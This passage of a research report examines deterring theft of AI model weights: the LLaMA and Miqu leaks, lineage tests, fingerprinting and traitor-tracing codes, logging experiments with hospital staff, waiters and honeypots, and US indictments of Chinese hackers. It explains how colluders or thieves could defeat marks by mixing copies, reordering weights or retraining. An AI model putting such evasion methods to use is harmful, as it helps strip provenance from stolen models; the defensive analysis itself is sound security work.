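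The weights probably carried no mark of who had received them. Presser found that the files from the link were identical to those in the torrent, but both were the leaker's copy, so the match doesn't show whether other applicants received the same files. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer, told The Verge that he had compared the leaked version with Meta's official one and that they matched. If his official copy came from a different applicant, as seems likely, Meta was sending everyone the same files. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reported that the leaker's unique identifier was in the model, but it probably meant the link, which Presser had seen.

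Presser guessed that Meta kept a list of the links it had sent and could find the leaker by checking them one by one. Meta wouldn't discuss the origin of the leak, and said only that some people had tried to circumvent its approval process. The link would also have been a messy clue, because anyone could download the model with it once Presser had publicised it. Meta's server may therefore have recorded many strangers' downloads under one applicant's link.

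On 20 March, a firm working for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's script, and GitHub applied it to a network of 403 repositories. The torrent did not depend on GitHub. *Runaway LLaMA* points out the irony that such enforcement mostly restrains people who follow the rules. Researchers at Stanford held back the weights of Alpaca, their own variant of LLaMA, while they discussed the matter with Meta, but anyone willing to ignore Meta's copyright could use the leaked model.

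Presser's case is relevant to deterrence because he published under his own name, so nobody had to trace him. He acknowledged that using someone else's private link might be illegal, but he thought Meta wouldn't risk its reputation among researchers by pursuing people who used a model it called open source. He seems to have been right, since the only known consequence for him was the copyright notice.

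In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had done to prevent a leak. They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread. According to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023), Meta had already decided to continue its open research despite the leak. It published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

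### Miqu: a watermark and a joke about attribution

Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a model, miqu-1-70b, to the model-hosting site Hugging Face, and someone posted a link to it on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* recounts how users worked out its origin. The model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and on one benchmark it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model. Some users guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized" (quantising a model means storing its weights at lower precision to save space).

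Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He described the file as a quantised, watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had built from Llama 2 for a few selected customers.

Mensch didn't say whether each customer's copy had a different watermark. If every copy had the same one, it could show only that the model was Mistral's. His confidence that the leak came from one customer suggests that Mistral had traced the copy, but the customer might have admitted it. Even a different watermark for each customer would not have identified the employee who leaked the model.

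Mensch left a comment on the leaked files saying that the poster "might consider attribution", rather than demanding that Hugging Face remove the model. Most of the users who replied in the thread, *Might consider attribution*, were delighted. One wanted the employee's name to credit them properly, while another objected that this was a stolen model and that Mistral owed nobody an early version. Other users converted the files to a higher-precision format and built new models from them. One of these, *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, carries a jokey disclaimer that it "contains leaked weights". Nobody seems to have announced any penalty for the employee or the customer.

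Meta and Mistral had reasons to be lenient. Both wanted outside developers to like them and build on their models, and Mistral had already moved on to better models than the one that leaked. A company that earns its money by keeping its best model private would have much more reason to sue, so the mild response to these leaks is a poor guide to what OpenAI or Anthropic would do.

### Comparing the weights

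Mensch's admission settled where Miqu came from. If a thief denied the theft, the developer would need a lineage test, which shows whether one model derives from another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes one that compares the models' weights directly.

Each layer of a language model has thousands of hidden units, which each perform part of the calculation. Their order doesn't matter, because swapping two units along with all their connections leaves the layer's results unchanged. The random numbers used to start training put the units in an arbitrary order, and further training adjusts the units without reordering them. Unit 57 in a model derived from another therefore tends to resemble unit 57 in the original, whereas if two companies trained their models separately, unit 57 in one might best match unit 3,012 in the other.

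The test pairs each unit with its closest counterpart and measures how well the two orders agree. If a layer had only ten units, two unrelated models would agree perfectly with a probability of

1 ÷ 10! = 1 ÷ 3,628,800.

Real layers are much larger, and the test combines the evidence from many of them. The result is a p-value, the probability that models that started from independent random numbers would agree at least this closely. A developer can therefore choose the false-positive rate. If it flags a model only when the p-value is below one in a million, it will wrongly flag about one in a million unrelated models.

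The Stanford team tried the test on 21 public models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. The test gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, had received 750 billion tokens of further training after Llama 2, more than a third of Llama 2's original training. A thief is unlikely to hide a model's origin just by training it further for a new purpose.

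For Miqu and Llama 2, *Independence Tests for Language Models* reports a p-value of 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. That is about the smallest number that ordinary software can store at full precision, so the true value may be lower. But this result wouldn't have helped Mistral prove that Miqu was its own, because any company's model based on Llama 2 should also match. To accuse a rival, Mistral would have to compare the rival's model with its own private weights and show that the two were more alike than their shared base model would explain. This problem will arise more often as more companies build on the same public models.

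The p-value is exact only if nobody has rearranged the weights to conceal their origin. Zhu and colleagues designed another test for cases where a suspect might have done this. Its results were close to zero for every related pair they tried, even when they had retrained whole layers from scratch, and behaved like ordinary p-values across 141 unrelated pairs. However, the test has no mathematically guaranteed false-positive rate, so a defence lawyer would challenge it on that basis.

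Tests that compare models' weights are becoming available as ordinary software. In May 2026 the networking company Cisco released a free toolkit that compares two models or searches a database for the model most closely related to a given one, according to AI Beat. The toolkit needs the suspect model's weights, so it doesn't work if the owner only lets people query the model over the internet.

### Comparing the answers

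A developer that can only query a suspect model has to judge where it came from by its answers. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for shared mistakes, using multiple-choice questions that the original model gets wrong. The idea comes from scholars who work out which medieval manuscripts were copied from which. Two scribes can both copy a passage correctly without having seen each other's work, but if they make the same odd mistakes, one probably copied from the other or both used the same source.

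The researchers keep a wrong answer as evidence only if the original model still gives it when they rotate the order of the options, and unrelated models seldom give it. The original must also score it far above the other options, so that a little further training won't change the answer.

This selection makes it easier to tell derived models from unrelated ones. On 40 random questions, a model derived from Qwen-2.5-7B agreed with Qwen 32 times, and an unrelated model did so 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the derived model agreed 39 times and the unrelated one 10 times, about what guessing among four options would produce.

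Across 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, the method recognised 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. That false alarm rate is low enough for choosing which models to investigate, but too high for accusing anyone of theft. If a developer tests 1,000 models and one is stolen, it has an 88% chance of catching the stolen one but should also expect about ten false alarms. A flagged model is then only about 8% likely to be the stolen one. Before accusing anyone, the developer would need more evidence, such as the model's weights obtained by court order.

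Zhang and colleagues also assume that the suspect model's owner isn't trying to evade the test. This assumption is reasonable for a company that carelessly broke a licence, but less so for a thief.

### What survives fine-tuning, quantisation and merging

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes another test. It uses prompts designed to reveal which of two words a model is more likely to output, and checks whether suspect models show the same pattern as the original. The table compares its results from the suspects' answers alone with those of the other tests.

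| Test | Original models | What had changed | Related models recognised | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, using weights | Llama 2 and others of the same design | Further training | 69 of 69 pairs | Set by the tester |
| Zhang and colleagues, using answers | Several families | Various changes to the weights | 87.8% | 1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, using answers | Several families | Prompts and settings in 91 deployments | 93.5% | 1% |
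| *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* | Llama-3-8B | Further training | 94.4% | 0% |
| *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* | Llama-3-8B | Quantisation | 87.5% | 0% |
| *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* | Mistral-7B | Further training | 88.3% | 0% |
| *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* | Mistral-7B | Quantisation | 96.9% | 0.6% |

A test that flags none of 300 unrelated models has a measured false-positive rate of 0%, but its true rate could still be as high as about 1%. The exact p-values from the weight test are much better evidence in court.

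*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares models by how they carry out their calculations. The resulting score stayed close to its maximum across fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, while two measures based directly on the weights fell clearly for some of them. But the weight test by Zhu and colleagues still worked after very long fine-tuning, so the choice of measure evidently matters a good deal.

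A developer can also plant a fingerprint in a model before releasing it, such as the secret phrase and response that Banerjee describes. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that planted fingerprints still worked after quantisation and that most models kept them after fine-tuning on two public datasets. Combining a model's weights with those of another model does more damage to fingerprints. *FPEdit* (2025) reports that when a fingerprinted Llama-2-7B was merged with its unmarked chat version, fewer fingerprints survived as the unmarked share grew. Ordinary questions never triggered the secret responses, so a fingerprint that survives is good evidence of a model's source.

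### A different mark for every recipient

These tests can show which developer's model leaked, but not which recipient's copy it was. To make copies traceable, the developer could give each recipient a different string of bits, encoded at a secret set of positions in the weights by raising the value slightly for a 1 or lowering it slightly for a 0.

With 1,000 recipients, ten bits are enough to give everyone a different mark, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. But nearly every possible string would then belong to somebody. If damage had scrambled the mark completely, the developer would still find a match about 98% of the time, and would accuse a recipient at random. With 30 bits, the chance that a random string matches any of the 1,000 marks is

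1,000 ÷ 2³⁰ = 1,000 ÷ 1,073,741,824 ≈ 0.00000093,

or just under one in a million.

That calculation requires a perfect match, and fine-tuning or quantisation may flip a few bits. If the developer accepts up to three wrong bits, each mark matches 4,526 strings instead of one, and the chance of a false match rises more than 4,000 times, to about 0.4%. Using a longer mark of 64 bits and accepting up to six wrong bits lowers the chance to about five in a billion. A model with billions of weights has enough room for 64 bits, even if the developer repeats each one thousands of times so that it survives.

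### When recipients compare their copies

Two recipients who compare their copies will find that the weights are identical except where their marks differ. They can then mix the two versions and leak a file that matches neither mark.

Suppose two of 1,000 recipients collude, and their 30-bit marks differ in 15 places. They take eight of those bits from the first copy and seven from the second, so the leaked mark matches the first recipient's in 23 places and the second's in 22. An innocent recipient's mark matches in 15 places on average, but about 0.26% of innocent recipients will match in 23 or more by chance. Two or three of the other 998 recipients can therefore be expected to look at least as guilty as the real leakers.

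Dan Boneh and James Shaw showed how to design codes that withstand this kind of collusion. Their codes rely on colluders being unable to see the parts of the mark that are the same in all their copies. Those parts end up in the leaked file, and a longer mark leaves more of them. If the two recipients had 300-bit marks and mixed them in the same way, one of their marks would match the leaked mark in at least 225 places. The chance of any innocent recipient's mark matching in that many places would be far below one in a billion.

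Simple counting stops working with larger groups, which can choose their bits so that no member stands out. Gábor Tardos's code addresses this by making some bits rare. For example, only 3% of recipients might have a 1 at a given position. A 1 there in the leaked mark is strong evidence against those few. Colluders who all have a 0 there can't tell that the position contains a mark, so they leave it unchanged. The developer adds up the evidence over the whole mark and accuses only people whose score is too high to be luck.

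The price is length, which for Tardos's code grows with the square of the number of colluders. If 10,000 bits were enough against two colluders, it would take about a million against 20. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes a later version that also works when the colluders destroy some of the bits. For a given level of security, its length grows in proportion to

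(c log c)² × log n ÷ (1 − δ),

where c is the number of colluders, n the number of recipients and δ the share of bits they destroy. Going from 10 colluders to 20 makes the mark nearly seven times as long, while going from a thousand recipients to a million only doubles it. The constants are also very large, so a practical mark could be much longer than the formula suggests.

A thief may be able to get several copies of a model without an accomplice. *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (2024) notes that in federated learning, where several organisations train a model together, one dishonest participant could do this by posing as two or more. An applicant for a restricted model could try the same thing, so vetting recipients also protects the marks.

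There seems to be no good published test of these codes in the weights of a large language model, so it is unclear how well they would work there. The standard example is tracing a pirated film, but people who copy a model may also retrain it or average its weights with another model's. Early schemes for neural networks assume that colluders only average their copies. According to *ZK-Trace* (2026), one of these schemes, DeepMarks, also assumes that the developer can read the mark perfectly, and it has no limit on false accusations that holds for every number of colluders. A newer scheme, BlackCATT, uses Tardos's codes in federated learning.

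### What a match proves

A developer needs the leaked file to read a mark in the weights. LLaMA and Miqu were easy to obtain because the leakers published them. If a company sells answers from a stolen model, the developer can run tests like Stemma on it but can't compare the weights directly. A thief who uses the model privately avoids both kinds of check.

Even a perfect match shows only which recipient's copy leaked. Suppose a mark proves that the leaked file came from a customer with 40 employees who could copy the weights. If investigators think there is a 20% chance that an outside hacker took them, each employee has, on average, only a 2% chance of being the thief. Nobody could convict one of the 40 on the mark alone. Marking each copy with the number of its access receipt would narrow the search to one account.

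The recipient could also argue that, because the developer knows all the marks, one of its own employees might have put the recipient's mark into a copy and leaked it. A developer that wants its marks to stand up in court should therefore let as few people as possible have access to both the list of marks and the means to copy the weights.

### Film screeners

Film studios have more experience with this kind of tracing. Before awards votes, they send voters advance copies of films, called screeners, and mark them so they can trace a pirated copy to the voter who received the screener. In 2004 the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, expelled the actor Carmine Caridi after investigators traced pirated films to his screeners. A federal court ordered him to pay Warner Bros. $300,000. Caridi had passed the films to an acquaintance, who copied them, so the marks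 identified Caridi but did not directly identify the person who made the copies.

In a less clear case in 2015, investigators traced a leaked copy of *The Hateful Eight* to a screener sent to a film executive, who said he had never seen the disc.

Screener recipients are among the easiest people to deter because the studios know who they are, most live within reach of American courts, and they have reputations and memberships to lose. Yet leaks continued for more than a decade after Caridi's expulsion. There doesn't seem to be a good study of whether marking reduced leaks, and one would be hard to do because the studios later replaced many of the discs with online viewing.

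## Field experiments: do people steal or snoop less when they know they are logged?

There doesn't seem to be a published experiment on whether logging deters people from stealing model weights either. One would be hard to run, because very few people have access to valuable weights and presumably very few of those would steal them. If 1% of people with access would steal in a given year (an invented figure) and logging cut that to 0.5%, researchers would need about 4,700 people with logging and 4,700 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By comparison, RAND's SL3 benchmark allows no more than 100 people to run their own code on the weights.

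The nearest evidence comes from hospital staff who looked at patients' records, waiters who stole from restaurants, and hackers who broke into decoy computers.

### Hospital staff and patients' records

Between January and July 2018, software at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 employees, all medical professionals, for opening the record of a patient they weren't treating and had no permission to see. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) compared those who received a warning with those who didn't. The warning, emailed on the night of the violation, told the employee that the hospital had identified them as opening a record without a known work-related reason, and that doing so violated the patient's privacy.

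| | Warned by email | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again by the end of July | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further violations | 4 | 326 |
| Average violations per employee, including the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |

The software recorded both groups in the same way, so the study measures the effect of contacting people, not of logging them. Logging without contact worked rather poorly, since 40% of the unwarned employees broke the rule again, on average between three and four more times each. The study doesn't report how much the staff knew about the software beforehand, so these employees may have known they were being logged and broken the rule anyway, or they may not have known.

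The paper doesn't explain clearly how the hospital chose whom to warn. It calls the study a nonrandomized trial, but its methods section says the 219 employees were selected at random, and the registry entry reproduced in MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access* also calls the trial randomized. The methods section also describes a statistical test on hospitals' Medicaid costs, which is unrelated to the study and presumably came from another paper. The reporting is careless, but only a very lopsided assignment could produce a gap between 2% and 40% by itself.

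One of the three researchers, Nick Culbertson, also had a commercial interest in the result. He was chief executive and co-founder of Protenus, the trial's lead sponsor, and the company promotes the finding in its *JAMA Open Network Article*.

The email may have worked for reasons other than fear. The hospital punished nobody until the trial was over, although warned employees could easily have expected punishment. Some of them may not have realised that the rule applied even to the records of relatives and friends. Of the 326 repeat violations in the unwarned group, 313 involved the same patient as the employee's first violation, which looks more like following the illness of someone they knew than gathering records to sell. A few warned employees may also have kept snooping in ways the software couldn't detect, such as asking a colleague to look.

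### Waiters and the till

Restaurant theft is closer to weight theft in that the employee does it for money. In a common trick, a waiter takes cash for a drink, then moves the drink in the restaurant's computer to a new table that has ordered the same thing. He reprints the first table's bill without the drink and keeps the difference. NCR, a maker of restaurant computer systems, sells software called Restaurant Guard that looks for patterns like this. At the time of the study, the software sent managers a weekly report naming the staff involved.

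*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 restaurants in five American chains that installed NCR's theft-monitoring software at different times. NCR also ran the software on older transactions, so the researchers could see earlier thefts that the managers couldn't. They compared the change at each restaurant after installation with the change over the same weeks at restaurants that didn't have the software yet. Installation dates seem to have depended on when NCR's team could get there, and they had little relation to theft before installation. This matters because the comparison would be misleading if restaurants had installed the software in response to rising theft.

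Theft that the software could identify fell by about $24 a week per restaurant, or 22%. The reduction grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third, which is encouraging because people often behave well only while a system is new. However, not every restaurant had data for a third month, so the two figures describe somewhat different groups.

A 22% fall also means most of the identifiable theft continued. The true change in total theft could be larger or smaller, because NCR designed the software to flag only thefts too blatant for an employee to explain away. Waiters could have switched to methods the software missed, or to taking food and drink from the storeroom, which the researchers couldn't observe.

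Sales rose by $2,975 a week, about 7%, more than 120 times the fall in identified theft. Pierce and colleagues think waiters who could no longer steal as much worked harder for tips, but say the software may also have stopped a lot of theft that it couldn't identify. The restaurants started receiving weekly rankings of their waiters at the same time, which might also have raised sales. But bartenders, who weren't ranked, also sold more after the installation, so the rankings probably weren't the main cause.

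Theft fell because employees changed their behaviour, not because honest staff replaced thieves. The fall was about the same when the researchers followed individual employees before and after the software was installed. In interviews, a few managers said they had fired the people the reports identified. Most were reluctant to, because training replacements is expensive and they would have had to replace a large share of their staff. They either announced the software or let word of it spread.

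The 22% is therefore the combined effect of logging, regular reports and some kind of warning. It doesn't measure what an unannounced log would have done, or a sign about a log that didn't exist. In the published version, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) also consider the possibility that employees felt more closely supervised in general.

Employees with a record of theft became more likely to leave after the installation. They weren't especially likely to leave in the two weeks after a report named them, so most of them probably quit rather than being fired. Pierce and colleagues suspect that they moved to restaurants where stealing was easier. An AI company that announces strict logging might lose a dishonest employee in the same way. That would be good for the company but may only move the problem to a competitor.

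Pierce and colleagues also cite a true field experiment, which the criminologist Daniel Nagin and colleagues published in 2002. Workers at call centres could report donations that nobody had promised. When the researchers raised the risk of an audit, some workers made up fewer donations. Deterring some people is useful in a call centre, where every honest report saves a little money, but it is less reassuring to the owner of model weights, because one person is enough to steal them.

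### Warnings to hackers on decoy computers

Hackers don't work for the company they break into, so a manager can't speak to them privately. Researchers have instead tested written warnings on honeypots, which are decoy computers set up only to be attacked. The warning usually says that unauthorised use is a crime and that the owner is recording everything.

*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) describes two experiments at an American university, one with 86 decoy computers and the other with 502. Some computers displayed a warning after an intruder had broken in, too late to prevent the break-in, and the others displayed nothing. Intruders who got the warning made shorter visits, but they didn't leave at once and they returned just as often.

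Even shortening a thief's visit would help an owner of model weights if the limit on outbound data is so low that copying the weights takes months. But later studies make the result look doubtful.

Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, found that a warning made intruders with limited rights on the machine less likely to enter commands, but had no such effect on intruders with full administrator rights. Holt (2017), in *On the Value of Honeypots to Produce Policy Recommendations*, took these findings to suggest that the warning doesn't deter intruders, particularly those with administrator rights. These intruders matter most for protecting model weights because they can read the memory and edit the log.

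Howell, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages*, looked for a subtler effect. They expected a frightened intruder to check early on whether anyone was watching, as a burglar checks whether anyone is at home. Their 295 decoys, at a Chinese university, displayed a moral appeal, a legal threat, a vague threat or nothing. Intruders entered commands in 478 of the break-ins. The share who began by looking around, within their first two commands, was as follows:

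| Message | Looked around early |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| Moral appeal | 67% |
| Legal threat | 70% |
| Vague threat | 68% |

These differences are small enough to be chance. Howell and colleagues ran 36 comparisons of individual and combined commands, and one was statistically significant at the 5% level. About two would be expected to reach that level even if the messages had no effect. Howell and colleagues note that many intruders may not have been able to read the messages. They also report that Hattie Jones, using the same data in 2014, found that the moral appeal reduced the number of commands while both threats increased it.

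### Most of the intruders were programs

A more basic problem with these experiments is that many of the intruders may have been programs rather than people. To get into one of these decoys, an intruder first had to try between 150 and 200 passwords. Few people would do that by hand, but a program can do it unattended.

In 2018 and 2019, researchers repeated the original experiment for a year on the same American university's network. They added a third set of decoys that displayed meaningless Latin text of the same length as the warning, to separate the effect of the warning's meaning from the effect of displaying any text. Neither text had a statistically reliable effect on how long intruders stayed, and the estimated effect across all visits was slightly larger for the Latin.

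In 3,619 of 3,795 visits, nobody typed anything. A program logged in and, at most, sent a command and collected the output, using a type of session that doesn't display a warning. The other 176 visits came from only 25 internet addresses.

A separate test at a British university measured more directly what share of visitors were people. After guessing a password, a visitor had to type the digit 5 to continue, which is easy for a person but stopped the attack programs of the time. The decoys presented this challenge 78,493 times, and visitors passed it 99 times, or about once in 800.

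A warning can shorten a program's visit without deterring anyone. Attack programs search the computer's reply for the characters that normally come just before a user types a command. If a long warning comes first, a badly written program may fail to find those characters and disconnect. This failure could explain the shorter visits in 2014.

That explanation means the decoy experiments are poor evidence about whether warnings deter people, because hardly any people took part. They also ended before hackers could use AI agents that understand warnings. Such an agent could pass a warning on to the hacker or ignore it.

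### What employees say they would do

Many more studies survey employees about security rules than observe their behavior. In a typical survey, employees read about someone who copies confidential files, estimate how likely the company is to catch that person and how harsh the punishment would be, and then say whether they would do the same.

In 2009, John D'Arcy and colleagues surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies. Those who were more aware of monitoring and security policies tended to expect more punishment and were less willing to break the rules. Simon Trang and Benedikt Brendel later pooled the results of many such studies and found that sanctions had some effect overall. They also found that deterrence theory predicted malicious behaviour better than carelessness.

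This is good news for owners of weights only if people do what they say they would. An employee who plans to steal has reason to lie, even on an anonymous form, and one who has never had an offer from a foreign company can't be sure how he would respond. Pooling many surveys makes the average more precise but fixes neither problem.

Surveys can also miss the people who would snoop or steal. *Continuance compliance of privacy policy of electronic medical records* surveyed staff at a hospital where about 2,900 people could open patients' records. It relied on volunteers, because the staff were too busy for everyone to take part, and questioned them only once. People who snoop may be less willing to volunteer. And if one employee in 1,000 would steal weights, even a perfectly random survey of 269 employees would have about a 76% chance of including no would-be thieves.

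A one-time survey also can't show what causes what. Employees who dislike breaking rules may pay more attention to the security training and learn more about the monitoring, which would make it look as if the monitoring had deterred them. The hospital experiment avoids this problem by changing only the email and then counting what people did.

### Certainty and severity

An owner with a limited budget has to choose between catching more people and punishing them harder. In the simple formula for deterrence, one can substitute for the other. The economist Gary Becker concluded in 1968 that it is efficient to monitor rarely and punish severely, because monitoring costs money and threats cost little. Pierce and colleagues note that companies seldom do this.

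Most criminologists think the companies are right. Nagin, who has reviewed decades of research on crime, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence. The workplace studies fit his conclusion. Hospital staff changed their behaviour during seven months in which the hospital punished nobody, and waiters changed theirs although few managers fired anyone. But neither study varied the penalty, so a harsher one might have had a larger effect.

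D'Arcy and colleagues, however, found in their survey that the expected severity of punishment mattered more than its certainty. Gary Kleck and other criminologists compared Americans' beliefs about the risk of punishment with the actual risk where they lived, and found almost no relation. If they are right, catching more thieves won't deter others unless somebody tells them about it.

Kleck's objection is less serious inside a company than in a city, because an employer can tell each person with access exactly what it records and can contact them the same day, while the police can't contact everyone who considers a burglary. The hospital's email probably had such a large effect because it told people directly that they had been caught.

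It is much harder to convince outsiders that they will be caught. Howell and colleagues cite research suggesting that hackers know the police are bad at catching them, and a warning on a screen doesn't make the police more likely to succeed.

### From patient records to weights

The hospital's 95% reduction was only in repeat snooping. All 444 employees had already opened a record by the time anyone could warn them, so it would be a serious mistake to conclude that a log with prompt emails would prevent 95% of weight thefts.

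In the unwarned group, 326 of the 551 violations (59%) were repeats, so preventing repeats protects many patients. Preventing repeats does little for a model's owner, because the thief may finish copying the weights before an email arrives that night, and the restaurants' weekly reports would arrive even later.

Contact could help if it came while the thief was still preparing to copy the files. An employee might search through folders that have nothing to do with her work, or request a key and be refused. If a security officer phones her within the hour, she learns that someone reads the log. None of the studies tested this, but it is fairly similar to what the hospital did. It might have worked on Ding early in the year he spent uploading Google's files, when he had taken only a few.

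It might equally have failed, since Ding downloaded the stolen files after Google's investigator did call him. An employee who is merely curious will probably stop after such a call, but one who plans to steal may hurry or look for an unmonitored route. A company should therefore suspend a suspect's access to the weights before contacting him, so that preventing theft doesn't depend on how he reacts.

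Stealing model weights also differs in how much the thief could gain. In a week, the average restaurant had about 15 waiters and bartenders at work and $108 of identified theft, or around $7 each. They stole less when they thought a manager might notice. A hospital worker who snoops on a neighbour out of curiosity gains even less than a waiter and has a career to lose. The risk of being noticed may not deter someone who could gain a stake in a start-up or a payment from a foreign intelligence service.

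Nurses and waiters also generally expect to be at work next week. Much of the effect of an email or a conversation comes from having to face the other person again. Someone who has already bought a one-way plane ticket doesn't have that worry, and is more concerned with how certain he is to be stopped before he boards.

Public warnings can even be unhelpful. Howell and colleagues cite studies in which signs reduced dangerous driving and open drug dealing, had no effect on prostitution, and seemed to encourage pickpocketing, perhaps by acting as an advertisement. A hacker who saw a message that a server held closely monitored model weights would know he had found the right server. The company can give employees the same information in staff training, where it doesn't help outsiders.

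The effect on casual misuse seems likely to carry over to AI companies. Researchers there may copy a checkpoint to a convenient but forbidden place, or open one out of curiosity, without intending to steal anything. The hospital study suggests that a message sent soon afterwards would stop most of them from doing it again, and the restaurant study suggests that announcing the monitoring would reduce such behaviour somewhat even before anyone got a message.

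Warning employees could indirectly help to catch real thieves. In the hospital, warned employees set off 58% fewer alerts each than unwarned ones. A security team with 1,000 alerts a month to review might have about 420 instead, and a planned theft would be easier to spot among them. A thief would also find it harder to claim that everyone ignores the rule. The estimate assumes that casual rule-breakers at an AI company would respond as the hospital's staff did, which is uncertain but easy to check.

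A company could run the hospital's experiment on its own staff. It would randomly choose half of the people who break a minor rule about handling checkpoints, message them the same day, and compare how many in each half break the rule again. If the effect were as large as in the hospital, about 20 people in each half would be enough to detect it, whereas a trial of weight theft would need thousands.

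## Accusing states in public: Chinese hacking from 2014 to 2026

Governments can't run that kind of experiment on one another, so the best evidence on whether a public accusation changes what a state steals comes from China, whose military hackers the United States began to charge by name in 2014. The hackers allegedly stole trade secrets, not model weights. China was reorganising its armed forces in the same years, so this evidence is much weaker than the hospital's.

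### From an indictment to an agreement

In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five officers of the Chinese army with hacking American companies. According to *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye, these were the department's first charges against a foreign government's staff for commercial hacking. China warned that the charges would endanger cooperation. The officers were in China, where American police could not arrest them.

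A year later, in April 2015, President Obama signed an order that allowed the government to freeze the property of foreign hackers. Newspapers then reported that he was preparing to use these sanctions against Chinese companies. A week before President Xi Jinping's visit in September, Obama said publicly that he was preparing measures. On 25 September the two presidents agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to give its companies a competitive advantage.

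The agreement wasn't legally binding, and it didn't cover military or political spying. It is unclear how it would apply to model weights, because the same model can write software for a company and look for targets for an army. FireEye had the same difficulty with stolen navigation technology, which also has commercial and military uses. A state caught with stolen weights could claim it wanted them for defence and so had kept its promise.

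### What FireEye counted

FireEye reviewed 72 hacking groups that it believed worked in China or for Chinese interests. From early 2013 to mid-2016 it found 262 break-ins by these groups into organisations' networks, 182 in the United States and 80 elsewhere. More than 70 of these break-ins were active in April 2014 but fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported a 90% fall in two years and said that security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its promise.

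The dates don't fit that reading very well, because the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit, and China may have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment.

The count also depends on what FireEye was able to see:

observed break-ins = actual break-ins × share that FireEye found and traced to China.

FireEye's data came from its own investigations, products and monitoring service, so it knew most about its customers' networks. It traced hackers to China from clues such as language settings in their software and the hours they worked, which a careful group can hide or fake. There was also little time to discover break-ins from early 2016 before FireEye published its count in June. This delay can't explain why the fall began in 2014, but it probably makes the count for the last few months too low.

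The hackers' activity probably did fall between 2014 and 2016, but by less than 90%. If they had been just as busy in 2016, FireEye would need to have become about 14 times worse at finding them, which seems too large a change for stealth and late discovery alone to explain. If their activity had halved, a sevenfold change would be enough.

The number of break-ins is the wrong measure for an owner of model weights, because a thief needs to steal them only once. Thirteen of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan between September 2015 and June 2016.

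### Why the break-ins fell

By 2018, the US Trade Representative had found that intrusions in line with China's industrial policy were continuing, as Goldsmith and Williams (2018) note in *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*. They add that several crimes described in the indictments of 2017 and 2018 took place after Xi's promise. The government also reported that commercial theft had surged over the previous year, although Goldsmith and Williams allow that the government may just have become better at detecting it.

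They offer two explanations for the apparent lull: China's hackers learned to hide their tracks or their links to the state, and Xi stopped officials from hacking companies on their own account. American charges and the threat of sanctions are the obvious alternative explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Indictment, May 2014 | The fall began at about that time. One group dropped its American targets after 2014 but continued in Taiwan, India and Japan. | Another group kept attacking chemical companies in the US, Germany and Japan with the same tools. |
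| Sanctions threat, 2015 | China made its promise within weeks of the press reports. | The fall was already a year old. |
| Xi's reorganisation | He took charge of internet security policy in February 2014 and was cracking down on misuse of state resources. | The main military restructuring came only in December 2015. |
| Quieter methods | One group replaced many of its tools after a report exposed them. | FireEye would have to have lost sight of almost everything. |

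These causes may also have worked together. *Attribution by Indictment*, a legal article, cites a 2016 essay in which Goldsmith argued that American accusations helped Xi centralise power and fight corruption. If so, the charges worked partly because they suited Xi, and they might not deter a theft he had ordered.

*Attribution by Indictment* also cites a Washington Post report from November 2015 that China had moved commercial hacking from the military to a civilian agency after the indictments. That would mean the indictments worked against the army but did not protect the companies. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two men with a 12-year hacking campaign in association with the Ministry of State Security, a civilian agency.

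FireEye credited a mixture of Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure. That seems right, although nobody can say how much each contributed. The threat of sanctions probably did more than the indictment to bring about the agreement, because China could still avoid the harm that sanctions would do to its companies.

### The argument over indictments

Goldsmith and Williams called the indictment strategy "a magnificent failure" when judged by its stated aims and the public evidence. An indictment exposes a few hackers and stops them from travelling to countries that might arrest them. Hackers and their superiors surely take that into account, but China gained billions of dollars from the thefts. The penalty in the simple formula for deterrence was therefore tiny, and it fell on employees while the gain went to the state.

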